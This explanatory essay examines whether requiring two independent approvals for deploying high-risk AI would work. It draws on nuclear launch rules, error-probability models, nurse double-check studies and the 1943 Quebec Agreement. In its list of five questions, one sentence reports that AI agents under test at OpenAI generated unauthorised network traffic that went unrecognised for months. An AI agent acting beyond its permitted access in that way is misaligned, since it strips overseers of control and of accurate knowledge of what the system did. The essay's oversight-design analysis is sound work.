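# Two-party authorisation for deploying high-risk AI systems, and whether consent survives competition

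## What two-party approval means and how it differs from consultation

Under two-party authorisation, an action may go ahead only if two separate parties each approve it, so no organisation can deploy a dangerous AI system on its own. The two parties might be the developer and a government, two companies, or two states. The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

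Governments have tried joint consent since the 1940s, first for the atomic bomb and later for missiles and air strikes. The practice is new in AI. In *Who Can Say No?*, a proposal for outside control of AI developers, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) judge that outsiders can ask, warn or publish at most of the leading laboratories but cannot stop anything. Requiring a second signature would give an outsider the formal power to stop a deployment, but whether that had any practical effect would depend on the signer's position. A party that cannot inspect the system, or that would lose its market by refusing, will usually sign.

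### What a refusal does

An approver can block a decision by refusing, which an adviser cannot do. Two Swedish institutions from Rosenbacke and colleagues' collection of older checks on power illustrate the difference. Under the constitution of 1809, ministers had the power of authorisation, because a decision of the king was void unless a minister also signed it. The minister who signed then answered for the decision. The Lagrådet, a council of senior judges that dates from 1909, is only consulted. It gives a public opinion on whether a proposed law is legally sound before parliament votes, but it cannot stop the bill. Consultation is a duty to hear the other party before acting, and the party that consults can still act alone.

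Consultation has some force, since a government that ignores the judges has to do so openly. But the two arrangements produce different outcomes when the parties disagree, which is the only time the rule matters. Agreements do not always make clear which of the two they contain. A reader can find out by asking whether the action could still lawfully go ahead if the other party said no.

An audit lets an outsider examine a system but gives them no say over it. In September 2026 Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the step but think the comparison makes it sound stronger than it is. A bank does not pay its own supervisor. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, in steps everyone knows in advance, and can ultimately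 freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with employee-level access and a right to publish has none of this, and is in their terms an auditor.

Even the bank supervisor is not quite a second approver, because the bank can carry on unless the supervisor intervenes. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had expressed concern about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers over the bank, but never the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Under two-party authorisation, nothing happens until the second party says yes. This makes a large difference in practice, because overworked or hesitant officials often don't respond. Small drafting choices can turn one arrangement into the other. For example, if a clause treats consent as given after thirty days without an objection, the second party only has a power to stop deployment, even if the clause is titled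 "approval".

Standing consent is approval given in advance for a specified class of actions, so each action doesn't need a new decision. The second party does agree, but before it knows the particular case. How much control it keeps depends on how narrowly the class is defined and whether it can withdraw its consent.

### Two people in one chain of command

Two-party approval differs from the two-person rule that missile crews follow, although the phrase "two keys" brings those crews to mind. The two-person rule requires two individuals, usually in the same organisation, to act together.

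Delta One was an underground launch centre in South Dakota from which two officers controlled ten Minuteman missiles, American nuclear missiles kept in silos. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the launch sequence began with a coded order over a loudspeaker. The officers authenticated the order and then unlocked a small red safe that held two launch keys. The safe had two locks, and both officers have to unlock it, according to the caption of the U.S. Air Force's *MAF life*, a 2015 photograph of such a safe at a Montana launch centre. In *Behind Blast Doors*, an account of a shift at Delta One, the retired officer Wilderman recalls that at each changeover the outgoing crew's locks came off the safe and the officers counted the keys and documents.

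Each officer then took one key to a separate console, and they turned them together. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. A launch also needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post. The crew's part took less than five minutes. The procedure for the current missile, the Minuteman III, is stricter. Wiese reports in *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the Air Force, that each crew must turn a key and three switches at the same moment, and that two separate crews must vote.

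All this guards against an officer who tries to launch without an order. Nobody asks the officers whether the order is wise. Only the President can give the order, and the President needs no second approval. A crew can't prevent the launch by refusing, because other crews can override its refusal.

The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires both members of a two-person team to have the commander's authorisation and to be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team. These requirements secure competence but not independence, which is the degree to which the second approver has its own information, judgement, money and interests. Both members have the same employer and commander, and they act on the same order.

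Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by face. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to detention, the rule does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

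Article 14(5) does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set 2 December 2027 as the start date for this class of system. When it does apply, the two people may both work for the organisation that uses the system, and they will judge only a single match, not whether the system should have gone into service.

A dual key is two-party authorisation between two organisations or states, sometimes enforced by a physical or digital lock. American nuclear missiles on allied soil are the standard example. Unlike the members of a launch crew, the holders of a dual key have no common superior who can order them both to turn their keys.

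### What there is to approve

Deployment means putting an AI system to use. A developer can release a system to the public, give access to a few chosen customers, or use the system itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines this last form, internal deployment, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. For example, a company might use an unreleased model in the research that leads to its next one.

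An approval rule that covers only "release" therefore lets internal use escape review, even though the most capable systems run internally first. The law may already reach further than public debate assumes. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some of the definitions explicitly include internal use. Others can be read either way, and a developer's lawyers would have good reason to argue for the narrower reading.

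Later updates raise a separate problem, because a model that two parties approved in March may by June have new tools, weaker safeguards or permission to work for longer without supervision. The developer can hardly repair a fault without asking if every change needs fresh consent, but if none does, the approval soon covers a system that nobody approved. The European Union faced a version of this problem when it moved the dates for its high-risk rules. High-risk systems already on the market before the rules apply come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a two-party arrangement used a similar test, a developer that decided for itself which changes were significant would also decide when the other party gets to vote.

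How a model is released determines whether consent can be withdrawn. A trained model is stored as weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. While the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access over the internet, it can cut off a customer or shut down the service, which stops further use but does not undo earlier harm. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Once people have done so, the developer cannot find every copy or make anyone delete it, and those who have a copy can retrain the model or remove its safeguards without asking.

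Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with the motor industry, where the law expects a manufacturer to be able to trace and recall every car it sold. They say the comparison fails for released weights, and add that an open model leaves no company in which to place a supervisor. A second approver can agree to a limited trial of a hosted model, watch what happens and change its mind. With open weights, it gets only one decision, which it must make before anyone outside has used the model at scale, and nobody can enforce a later approval requirement on the model's use. Theft of the weights also removes this later control, and the approver doesn't get even the one decision.

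### Five questions for any arrangement

Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a person can stop a system only if they have authority, information, independence and time. To distinguish a working rule from a nominal one, we can ask five questions, one about each of these conditions and one about what is lost by using them.

1. Who holds each approval? The answer should reach past the name of an institution to the person who decides, and to whoever appoints, pays and can dismiss that person. NASA has a separate team check software whose failure could kill astronauts, and it gives the team separate managers and a separate budget, on the view that one kind of separation is not enough. A safety board that the developer's chief executive can replace would fail this test however eminent its members.

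2. Can either party physically act alone? Twelve feet between two switches makes solitary action impossible. A contract or a statute only makes it unlawful, and a developer with the weights on its own servers can run the model whatever it has signed. Legal penalties may still be enough to hold it back, but they work after the event, and only if someone finds out.

3. What does the second party know? It may run its own tests on the full system, or it may read a summary that the developer wrote. Even full access does not guarantee understanding. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents the company was testing. They did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside approver who had relied on the company's account in June would have learned nothing of it, because the company did not yet know.

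4. How long does it have? A launch crew needs only minutes because it has only to establish that an order is genuine. Judging whether a new AI system is dangerous is a much larger task, and a deadline that suits the developer's release date may allow for no more than a check of the paperwork.

5. What does refusal cost it? The cost of refusal is what a party loses by withholding consent, including ground lost to rivals. On Rosenbacke and colleagues' account, a laboratory that pauses alone may throw away years of effort and fall behind its rivals, and nobody is safer for it, because the rivals carry on. The same reasoning applies to a government that sees its national companies as runners in a race with another state, and to an investor whose returns depend on the launch.

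The last question is the hardest to settle in the text of an agreement. A treaty or contract can name the approvers, require a lock, grant access and set a timetable. It cannot so easily limit what a party loses by refusing, because much of that loss comes from competitors who never signed.

### Two ways to fail

A two-party rule can fail by letting a dangerous system through or by blocking a useful or urgent action. The missile force calls its protection against the first kind of failure nuclear surety, which Wiese reports as the ability to prevent a launch the President has not ordered. It calls its protection against the second positive control, the ability to carry out a launch the President has ordered, whatever stands in the way.

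Most advocates of a second approval for AI want to prevent dangerous releases. How much a second approver helps depends on whether the two parties tend to make the same mistakes. Blocking a useful release can also do damage, though this gets less attention. Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Giving it to the engineers who maintain hospital networks might let them fix flaws before criminals find them, but the flaws stay open while the second party deliberates. A second veto almost inevitably makes this kind of loss more likely, because another party's doubt, delay or private interest can now stop a release.

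Designers can loosen the rule, but this may weaken the second party's veto. The Department of the Air Force permits departures from its two-person requirement when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, and specifies that war exercises do not count. An AI rule could have a similar exception, but a developer under commercial pressure would have a motive to claim emergencies, so someone else would have to declare them. The missile force also lets other crews override one that refuses. The AI equivalent would be a third body with the power to overrule a refusal. If that body were as independent of the developer as the second party, the rule would require two approvals out of three; otherwise, the second party would only be consulted.

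## How much a second approval reduces error

Simple probabilities show how many dangerous systems a second approval stops and how many safe ones it blocks. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* for organisations that choose among projects. In their model, reviewers sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. How often the organisation errs depends on how it combines the reviewers' judgements.

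Sah and Stiglitz compare two ways of approving projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one reviewer's approval is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones. Two-party authorisation is a hierarchy in this sense, even when neither party is the other's superior. An industry of rival developers who decide separately what to release is closer to a polyarchy.

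### A worked example

Suppose each reviewer passes a dangerous AI system with probability a = 0.2 and refuses a safe one with probability b = 0.1. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose also that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more or less likely.

If both reviewers must approve, a dangerous system gets through only when both miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A safe system gets through only when both recognise it as safe, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the pair refuses 19% of safe systems. The results for other rules can be calculated the same way.

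| Rule | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two reviewers must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two reviewers may approve | 36% | 1% |
| Two of three reviewers must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |

The two-out-of-three rule produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer, but it requires more reviewing. Sah and Stiglitz study this kind of rule in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), asking how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should need when the cost of evaluation is taken into account. Adding a third body that can overrule a refusal would give the accuracy shown in the table only if its mistakes were as independent as those of the other two.

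### When the second approval pays

Whether 4% and 19% is a better result than 20% and 10% depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the share of submitted systems that are dangerous, D the harm from releasing one of them, V the value of a safe system in use, and c the average loss from the delay that the second review causes.

The second reviewer changes the outcome only for systems that the first reviewer has passed. The first reviewer passes a fraction a of the dangerous systems, and the second stops a fraction 1−a of those, so the harm avoided is p·D·a(1−a). The first reviewer also passes a fraction 1−b of the safe systems, and the second wrongly refuses a fraction b of those, so the value lost is (1−p)·V·b(1−b). The net value of the second approval, per system submitted, is

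p·D·a(1−a) − (1−p)·V·b(1−b) − c.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous (p = 0.05), and a single reviewer passes 10 of those and refuses 95 safe systems. Requiring a second approval cuts dangerous releases to 2 but raises safe refusals to 180.5. It therefore stops 8 more dangerous systems and blocks 85.5 more safe ones. If delay does no harm, the second approval is worthwhile only when D is more than about 10.7 times V.

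The threshold depends heavily on p. If one system in a hundred is dangerous, D must exceed about 56 times V, but if one in five is, 2.25 times is enough. Two people who agree about how good the reviewers are can therefore disagree about whether to add a second one if they have different estimates of how common dangerous systems are. The threshold is also a reason to confine the rule to high-risk systems. A model that might help someone start an epidemic could easily do more than 56 times as much damage as a typical safe model does good, but few people would think this of a slightly unreliable translation tool.

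The calculation also assumes that a refused system is never released, so all of V is lost. If the developer can answer the objection and release the system a month later, only a month's use is lost, and the threshold falls in proportion. If the loss is only a tenth of V, the threshold falls to about 1.07 times V.

On the same figures, for every 1,000 systems submitted, requiring approval from both of two reviewers instead of two out of three would stop about 3 more dangerous systems but block about 154 more safe ones. Leaving aside the third reviewer's pay, the stricter rule is better only if D exceeds about 48 times V.

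### When reviewers make the same mistakes

So far the reviewers have erred independently, which is the most favourable assumption for a second approval. Let r be the correlation between their mistakes, where r = 0 means independence and r = 1 means that they always reach the same verdict. The probability that both pass a dangerous system is then

a² + r·a(1−a).

With r = 0.5 this comes to 12%, three times the figure for independent reviewers. The pair also refuses fewer safe systems, 14.5% instead of 19%, because more of their false alarms fall on the same systems. Correlation thus shrinks the benefit and the cost of the second approval together, and its net value becomes

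(1−r)[p·D·a(1−a) − (1−p)·V·b(1−b)] − c.

If c = 0, the threshold for D stays at 10.7 times V for any r below 1 (at 1, the second approval changes nothing). A higher r reduces the benefit of the second approval but not the loss from delay. Suppose that D is 20 times V and the delay from the second review reduces value by 5% of V. Independent reviewers then produce a net gain of about 2.5% of V per system. With r = 0.5, the result is a net loss of about 1.3% of V, although the harm, the delay and each reviewer's skill are unchanged.

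The formula uses a single r for both kinds of mistake, which may be too generous. Reviewers may miss the same dangers because they rely on the same standard tests, but doubt safe systems for different reasons. If r is 0.5 for missed dangers and zero for false alarms, the threshold doubles to about 21 times V.

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers never communicate. Suppose nobody misses the half of dangerous systems that are easy to recognise, but each reviewer misses 40% of the hard half. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all dangerous systems. Two reviewers will both miss 16% of the hard half, which is 8% of all dangerous systems and twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent. If a system is dangerous because of an ability that no current test can bring out, every reviewer will miss it, and adding another reviewer will only cause delay.

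The Institute for Safe Medication Practices makes a related distinction in *Independent Double Checks*. An endogenous error arises within one person, such as a slip in calculating a dose, and a second person will rarely make the same one. An exogenous error comes from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label, and is likely to mislead both people. A government reviewer who works from the developer's own account of its tests is exposed to exogenous error, because if the developer ran the wrong tests, both approvals are based on them.

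### If each reviewer relies on the other

A second reviewer can also change how carefully the first one works. Suppose each expects the other to catch any danger, and each one's chance of approving a dangerous system, a, rises from 0.2 to 0.45. If their mistakes are independent, the two reviewers together pass 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of dangerous systems, the same as one careful reviewer. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they pass about 33%, so requiring the second approval makes a dangerous release more likely than relying on one careful reviewer.

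The larger risk is that the first reviewer becomes less careful. If the first reviewer stays careful, adding a second can't increase the number of dangerous releases, however little work the second does. But a developer that knows a government agency will check its model may cut its own testing. If the agency then approves everything because it assumes the developer tested thoroughly, 45% of dangerous systems get through.

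After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to add guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might reduce security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists the three mechanisms in Sagan's argument: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

Common-mode error is a single fault that defeats several protections at once. For example, an added guard may be an accomplice who can let thieves past all the others. The second approver of an AI system poses a similar risk if it needs a copy of the weights to run its tests, because thieves could then steal them from two places.

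The loss of effort just described is called social shirking. Overcompensation means taking more risk because the extra protection feels safe. Here it would raise p, the share of submitted systems that are dangerous. If the reviewers were independent, developers would have to submit five times as many dangerous systems to cancel the benefit of the second approval. With r = 0.5, a rise in p from 5% to about 8.3% would cancel it.

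Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees with Sagan's central point that guards, unlike spare parts in a machine, affect one another's performance. Bunn adds that the problem arises wherever someone decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Ghaffarzadegan used a computer simulation to add guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's hypotheses. A simulation can show that the mechanisms are coherent, but it can't show how strong they are among real people.

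### What hospitals have measured

Some measurements come from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Both nurses work for the same employer, so this is a two-person rule. Studies of these checks provide evidence about shared mistakes and reduced effort, but not about what happens when the two parties have different interests.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched for every study on the subject up to October 2018 and found 13. Ten observed ordinary practice, two were randomised trials on hospital wards, and one was a randomised trial with a simulated patient. None measured harm to patients. The reviewers rated only three as good. One of these found fewer errors with double checks, one found no significant difference, and one reported only how often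 nurses followed the double-checking rule.

The favourable result came from a Finnish hospital, where observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses. The odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses had checked the dose. But the checks weren't assigned at random, so the double-checked doses may have differed in other ways.

The simulation involved 43 pairs of nurses and included two planted errors. Among nurses who had to double-check, 33% caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who made a single check. All of the double-checkers caught a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. The differences are large, but the sample was small and the two groups handled different drugs. The double-check group had insulin, which nurses may treat more cautiously whether or not a double check is required.

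The two ward trials were larger but provided weaker evidence. One covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards and found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks, compared with 2.98 without. It relied partly on voluntary incident reports, and errors fell on all the wards as the study went on. The other trial covered 5,238 insulin injections. The apparent benefit of double checking was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the same nurse giving many of the injections. That trial also counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-check group but from patient records in the other group, which probably made double checking look more effective than it was.

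ISMP is more hopeful. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* accepts that good studies are scarce but defends the selective use of double checks. *Independent Double Checks* cites pharmacy studies in which a second person caught 95% of errors, and calculates that such a check would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. That calculation holds if the second person catches the same share of the errors that get past the first person in practice. In one of these studies, the researchers planted the errors. Mistakes that a careful colleague has already missed may be harder to spot.

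Newer research addresses independence directly. Johanna Westbrook, who co-wrote the 2020 review, now wants hospitals to stop making double checks compulsory. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) bases much of its case on two studies by Westbrook's team.

In one of them, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, but the nurses did one for only 36, or 1%. For another 92.5%, two nurses checked, but one gave the other information about what she should find. Errors, which included any departure from the prescription or from hospital policy, were about as common with a double check (72 per 100 doses) as without a complete one (71 per 100). The study therefore shows that the usual practice achieved little, but not whether independent checks would have worked,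 because the nurses did so few.

The same study found a more encouraging result for medicines where the second check was optional. Nurses asked for a check about a quarter of the time, and errors were less common with one, at 29 per 100 doses compared with 37 without. Colleagues may pay more attention when someone asks for their help than when a rule requires it, but the nurses who asked may also have been more careful.

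The other study was a randomised trial that required paired nurses to check independently. It put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through two-hour simulations with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs. Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%, a smaller improvement than the formula predicts. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors, two independent nurses should both miss about 11%, but the pairs missed 22%. If nurses tried as hard in pairs as alone, that gap implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses.

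Reduced effort probably explains part of the shortfall. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. Pairing brought these nurses no significant gain, and the measured detection rate was slightly lower in pairs (67%) than alone (73%). Correlation between the checkers' errors could not by itself make a pair worse than one of its members. Experienced nurses caught 82.5% of errors in pairs, compared with 63.2% alone, and the paired rate is close to what independence predicts. Westbrook's summary that nurses in pairs were 10% less likely to detect errors appears to describe the individual nurse, since the pairs together caught more.

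Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped its compulsory double check for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, reported errors, length of stay and deaths did not change significantly. Staff reports miss many errors, which weakens the result on errors, but a large benefit from the old rule would probably have appeared in at least one of these measures.

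Nurses rarely check independently, even when the rules require it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found mostly practical reasons: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms, no second nurse nearby, and a belief that the check was unnecessary. They also point out that hospitals often record only that a second check took place, not how well it was done. In a 2016 survey that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

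Nurses check a dose in minutes and an AI review takes weeks, so the percentages don't apply to AI, but the conditions that weakened the checks might. A board that approves two or three new models a year can treat each as a serious decision, but one that signs off every weekly update is in much the same position as the nurses in Sydney.

### Making the second judgement independent

A second reviewer's independence can matter as much as their skill. In the worked example, adding an equally good reviewer whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 with the first one's lets 12% of dangerous systems through. Adding a fully independent reviewer who misses half of all dangerous systems would let 10% through. Government staff will often know less about a new model than the people who built it, but they can still reduce error considerably if they look at different evidence.

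Separate evidence means the second reviewer chooses and runs its own tests on the full system. Two teams that apply the same public benchmark have one source of evidence between them. The same is true if both use the same AI model to grade the results, because its blind spots will affect both verdicts. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise count one model checking another as a single source of evidence.

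Giving reviewers their own managers and budget, as NASA does for its software checkers, protects their verdict once they have reached it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two examples of checkers that lacked this protection. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts, and both firms collapsed. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. For AI, the researchers propose that developers pay into a common fund from which an outside body would pay reviewers, so that no developer pays its own. They concede that reviewers would still depend on developers for access, and that many would have worked for one or hope to.

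The second reviewer's instructions also affect how many errors they catch. In a simulation that ISMP cites, nurses using a general checklist caught 15% of cases in which a medicine was about to go to the wrong patient. When the checklist told them to verify the patient's identity, they caught 80%. Someone reviewing an AI system could likewise write down, before testing begins, which dangerous abilities they will look for and what result would make them refuse approval. This would also make it harder to change the pass mark when a release date is close.

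Finally, the second reviewer should reach a judgement before seeing the first verdict. ISMP's example of a bad check is a nurse who holds up a syringe, says how much insulin is in it and asks a colleague to confirm. Two outside bodies could avoid this by recording their verdicts and reasons separately before exchanging them. Reviewing at the same time would also add less delay than reviewing one after the other.

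When the first party is the developer, the second reviewer can't be wholly blind to the developer's decision, because a developer only submits a system it wants to release. The reviewer can still run its tests and write down its findings before reading the developer's safety report.

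## The Quebec Agreement: mutual consent to use the atomic bomb, 1943 to 1948

In August 1943, nearly two years before anyone had an atomic bomb, the United States and Britain agreed that neither would use one against a third country without the other's consent. This promise was part of the Quebec Agreement, which President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed in secret at a conference in Canada. It lasted until January 1948, and the two governments invoked the consent requirement once.

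### What each side gave

Britain started ahead. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready before the war ended. Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that October, but Churchill took two months to answer and the projects stayed separate. By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British work, warned Churchill that the work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should use it to secure a partnership while it still could. The Americans had already decided they could manage alone, and by early 1943 they had stopped sharing information.

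British officials calculated that a British project could take five years, 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and advised approaching the Americans again first. Churchill pressed Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins to resume cooperation, and American scientists came to think that a few British specialists would be useful. After talks in London in July 1943, Anderson drafted an agreement and took it to Washington.

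In the text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, the two countries first promised never to use the weapon against each other, not to use it against third parties without each other's consent, and not to give third parties information about it except by mutual consent. Under a fourth clause, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department history, the President would set the terms on which Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war. Churchill disclaimed any commercial interest beyond what the President thought fair.

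Britain also contributed its scientists and gave up building its own plants during the war. In return it regained access to some American work. The two sides would exchange scientific research freely, but they would need a separate arrangement each time they shared information about designing and running large plants.

The consent clause applied equally to both countries, but only the United States was building bombs, so in practice it restricted only the United States. Britain wanted the clause partly to protect itself. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Robert Lovett, the second-ranking official at the State Department, explained in 1947 that the British had feared reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in Europe. The clause was the only part of the agreement that troubled Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War.

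### A committee that seldom met

The agreement created a Combined Policy Committee in Washington to oversee the joint project. It had three American members, two British and one Canadian. Canada had not signed the agreement but was contributing to the work. Stimson, the chairman, learned of his appointment on the morning of the first meeting, in September 1943. The committee met only eight times in two years. A technical subcommittee could act without the full committee whenever the subcommittee's members were unanimous.

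Much of the committee's business concerned the exchange of information and the supply of uranium. The agreement set no procedure for giving consent. It did not specify who would ask for consent, what the other side had to know, or how long it would have to decide.

Roosevelt and Churchill reserved the largest questions for themselves. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, they wrote a memorandum that first raised the prospect of using the bomb against Japan. In it they rejected an international agreement on the bomb's "control and use", and promised that full atomic collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries agreed to end it.

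Hardly anyone in Washington knew this memorandum existed. When the senior British member of the committee, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, mentioned it in June 1945, the Americans could not find their copy. Britain sent Stimson a photocopy in July, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, doubted it was genuine. The original turned up many years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. A filing clerk had apparently seen "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, and thought the memorandum was about naval guns or boiler tubes.

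### The consent of 4 July 1945

On 30 April 1945 Wilson told London that the Americans would soon need a British answer on using the bomb. In *Britain and Hiroshima*, Hymans (2009) uses the British archives to reconstruct what followed. Anderson asked Churchill for his views on 2 May, and Churchill replied on 21 May. Anderson drafted instructions for Wilson the same day, but Churchill did not return them until 18 June. Wilson asked for final confirmation on 28 June, and Churchill initialled the note on 1 July.

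The committee met at the Pentagon three days later. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that Wilson said his government concurred in the use of the weapon against Japan. He added that Churchill might wish to discuss the matter at his coming meeting in Germany with President Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April. The committee then "took note" that the two governments had agreed. The governments had made the decision before the committee met, and the published extracts show no debate about it.

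This was very broad standing consent. As Hymans points out, it covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets the Americans might choose. Britain did not ask for a limit on the number of bombs or for a warning to the Japanese. Britain agreed twelve days before the first test explosion, so nobody yet knew for certain whether the weapon would work or how powerful it would be.

Britain had good information from its scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the bomb was designed. But this information did not reach the people who might have questioned the decision. Churchill repeatedly refused to brief the full cabinet or the chiefs of staff, so Britain's approval was largely his alone. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as Prime Minister eleven days before Hiroshima, later said that he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

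The question received little scrutiny, even though there was time for more. Sixty-five days passed between Wilson's first message and the meeting, and Churchill had the question for 47 of them.

### Whether Britain could have refused

Historians disagree about why Churchill consented so easily. John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, who wrote the official British histories, believed that the British expected their opinion to make little difference. Gowing, whom Hymans quotes, wrote that Britain left the question "largely to the Americans" and that ministers did not think they needed to form a view on it. Both also say that Britain hoped to earn atomic cooperation after the war by raising no objections. On this account, Britain could lawfully have refused, but it would have lost the postwar cooperation it most wanted and probably would not have stopped the bombing.

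Other historians, including Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, argue that Churchill valued the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. If so, he did not want to refuse consent to its use.

Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as a single actor. In March 1944 Anderson urged Churchill to tell the War Cabinet and the chiefs of staff about the bomb, and to have officials study international control. He also raised the idea of inviting the Russians to help design the scheme. Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" beside the proposal to tell more people. Anderson and Lord Cherwell, the Prime Minister's science adviser, then arranged for the physicist Niels Bohr to make the case in person, but Churchill interrupted him constantly and refused to listen. In 1945 Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to Stimson on his own initiative and suggested giving the Japanese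 48 hours' warning.

Hymans accepts that Britain could hardly have vetoed a determined American decision. He thinks the better opportunity came in 1944, when American thinking was unsettled and British officials might have shaped it, but Churchill prevented them from trying. Hymans thinks Churchill consented readily in 1945 because he had not grasped how much the bomb would change international politics. Churchill understood this only on 22 July, when he read the full report of the test and abruptly dropped his opposition to telling the Russians.

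The slow replies are part of Hymans's evidence, but they fit Gowing's account equally well, since a Prime Minister who regarded his answer as a formality had no reason to hurry. Stronger evidence for Hymans's view is that on 18 July Churchill urged Truman to soften the surrender terms for Japan, so he evidently believed that Britain had some say in the Pacific war.

An outright British refusal would have had only diplomatic force. The Americans held the bombs and the aircraft, and Truman later wrote, in a passage reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Editor’s Note*, that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb was his. Britain could more plausibly have attached a condition to its consent, such as Halifax's warning. Truman would then have had to accept a delay or break a written promise to his closest ally. Nobody in London tried this, so we cannot know which he would have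 chosen.

### From consent to consultation

In November 1945 Attlee and the Canadian Prime Minister, Mackenzie King, came to Washington to settle what would happen to the partnership in peacetime. On 16 November they and Truman signed a short statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Groves and Anderson signed a longer memorandum, which replaced "mutual consent" to the use of atomic weapons with "prior consultation" and so would have ended the British veto.

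When the committee discussed the memorandum, Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, said it would completely supersede the Quebec Agreement, according to minutes published by the U.S. State Department. But the memorandum was only a working paper for a new agreement, which the governments never completed. The United Nations Charter, which had just come into force, requires members to register their treaties. Arneson explains that American officials argued in 1946 that any change to the secret wartime terms would have to be registered, and that publicity might upset the United Nations talks on international control. This left the status of the consent clause unclear.

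The talks broke down in April 1946, mainly over sharing information. Attlee thought that because Britain had given up its own work during the war, "full and effective cooperation" entitled it to American help with the reactors it had decided to build. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science.

Congress then settled the point without knowing about the wartime promises. The McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, classed most atomic information as "restricted data" and barred officials from giving it to any other country. British scientists lost access to papers they had written days earlier. The loss of the Hyde Park memorandum may have contributed to Congress's ignorance but can't fully explain it, because Stimson had received the British photocopy a year before the Act passed, and the Quebec Agreement had never been lost.

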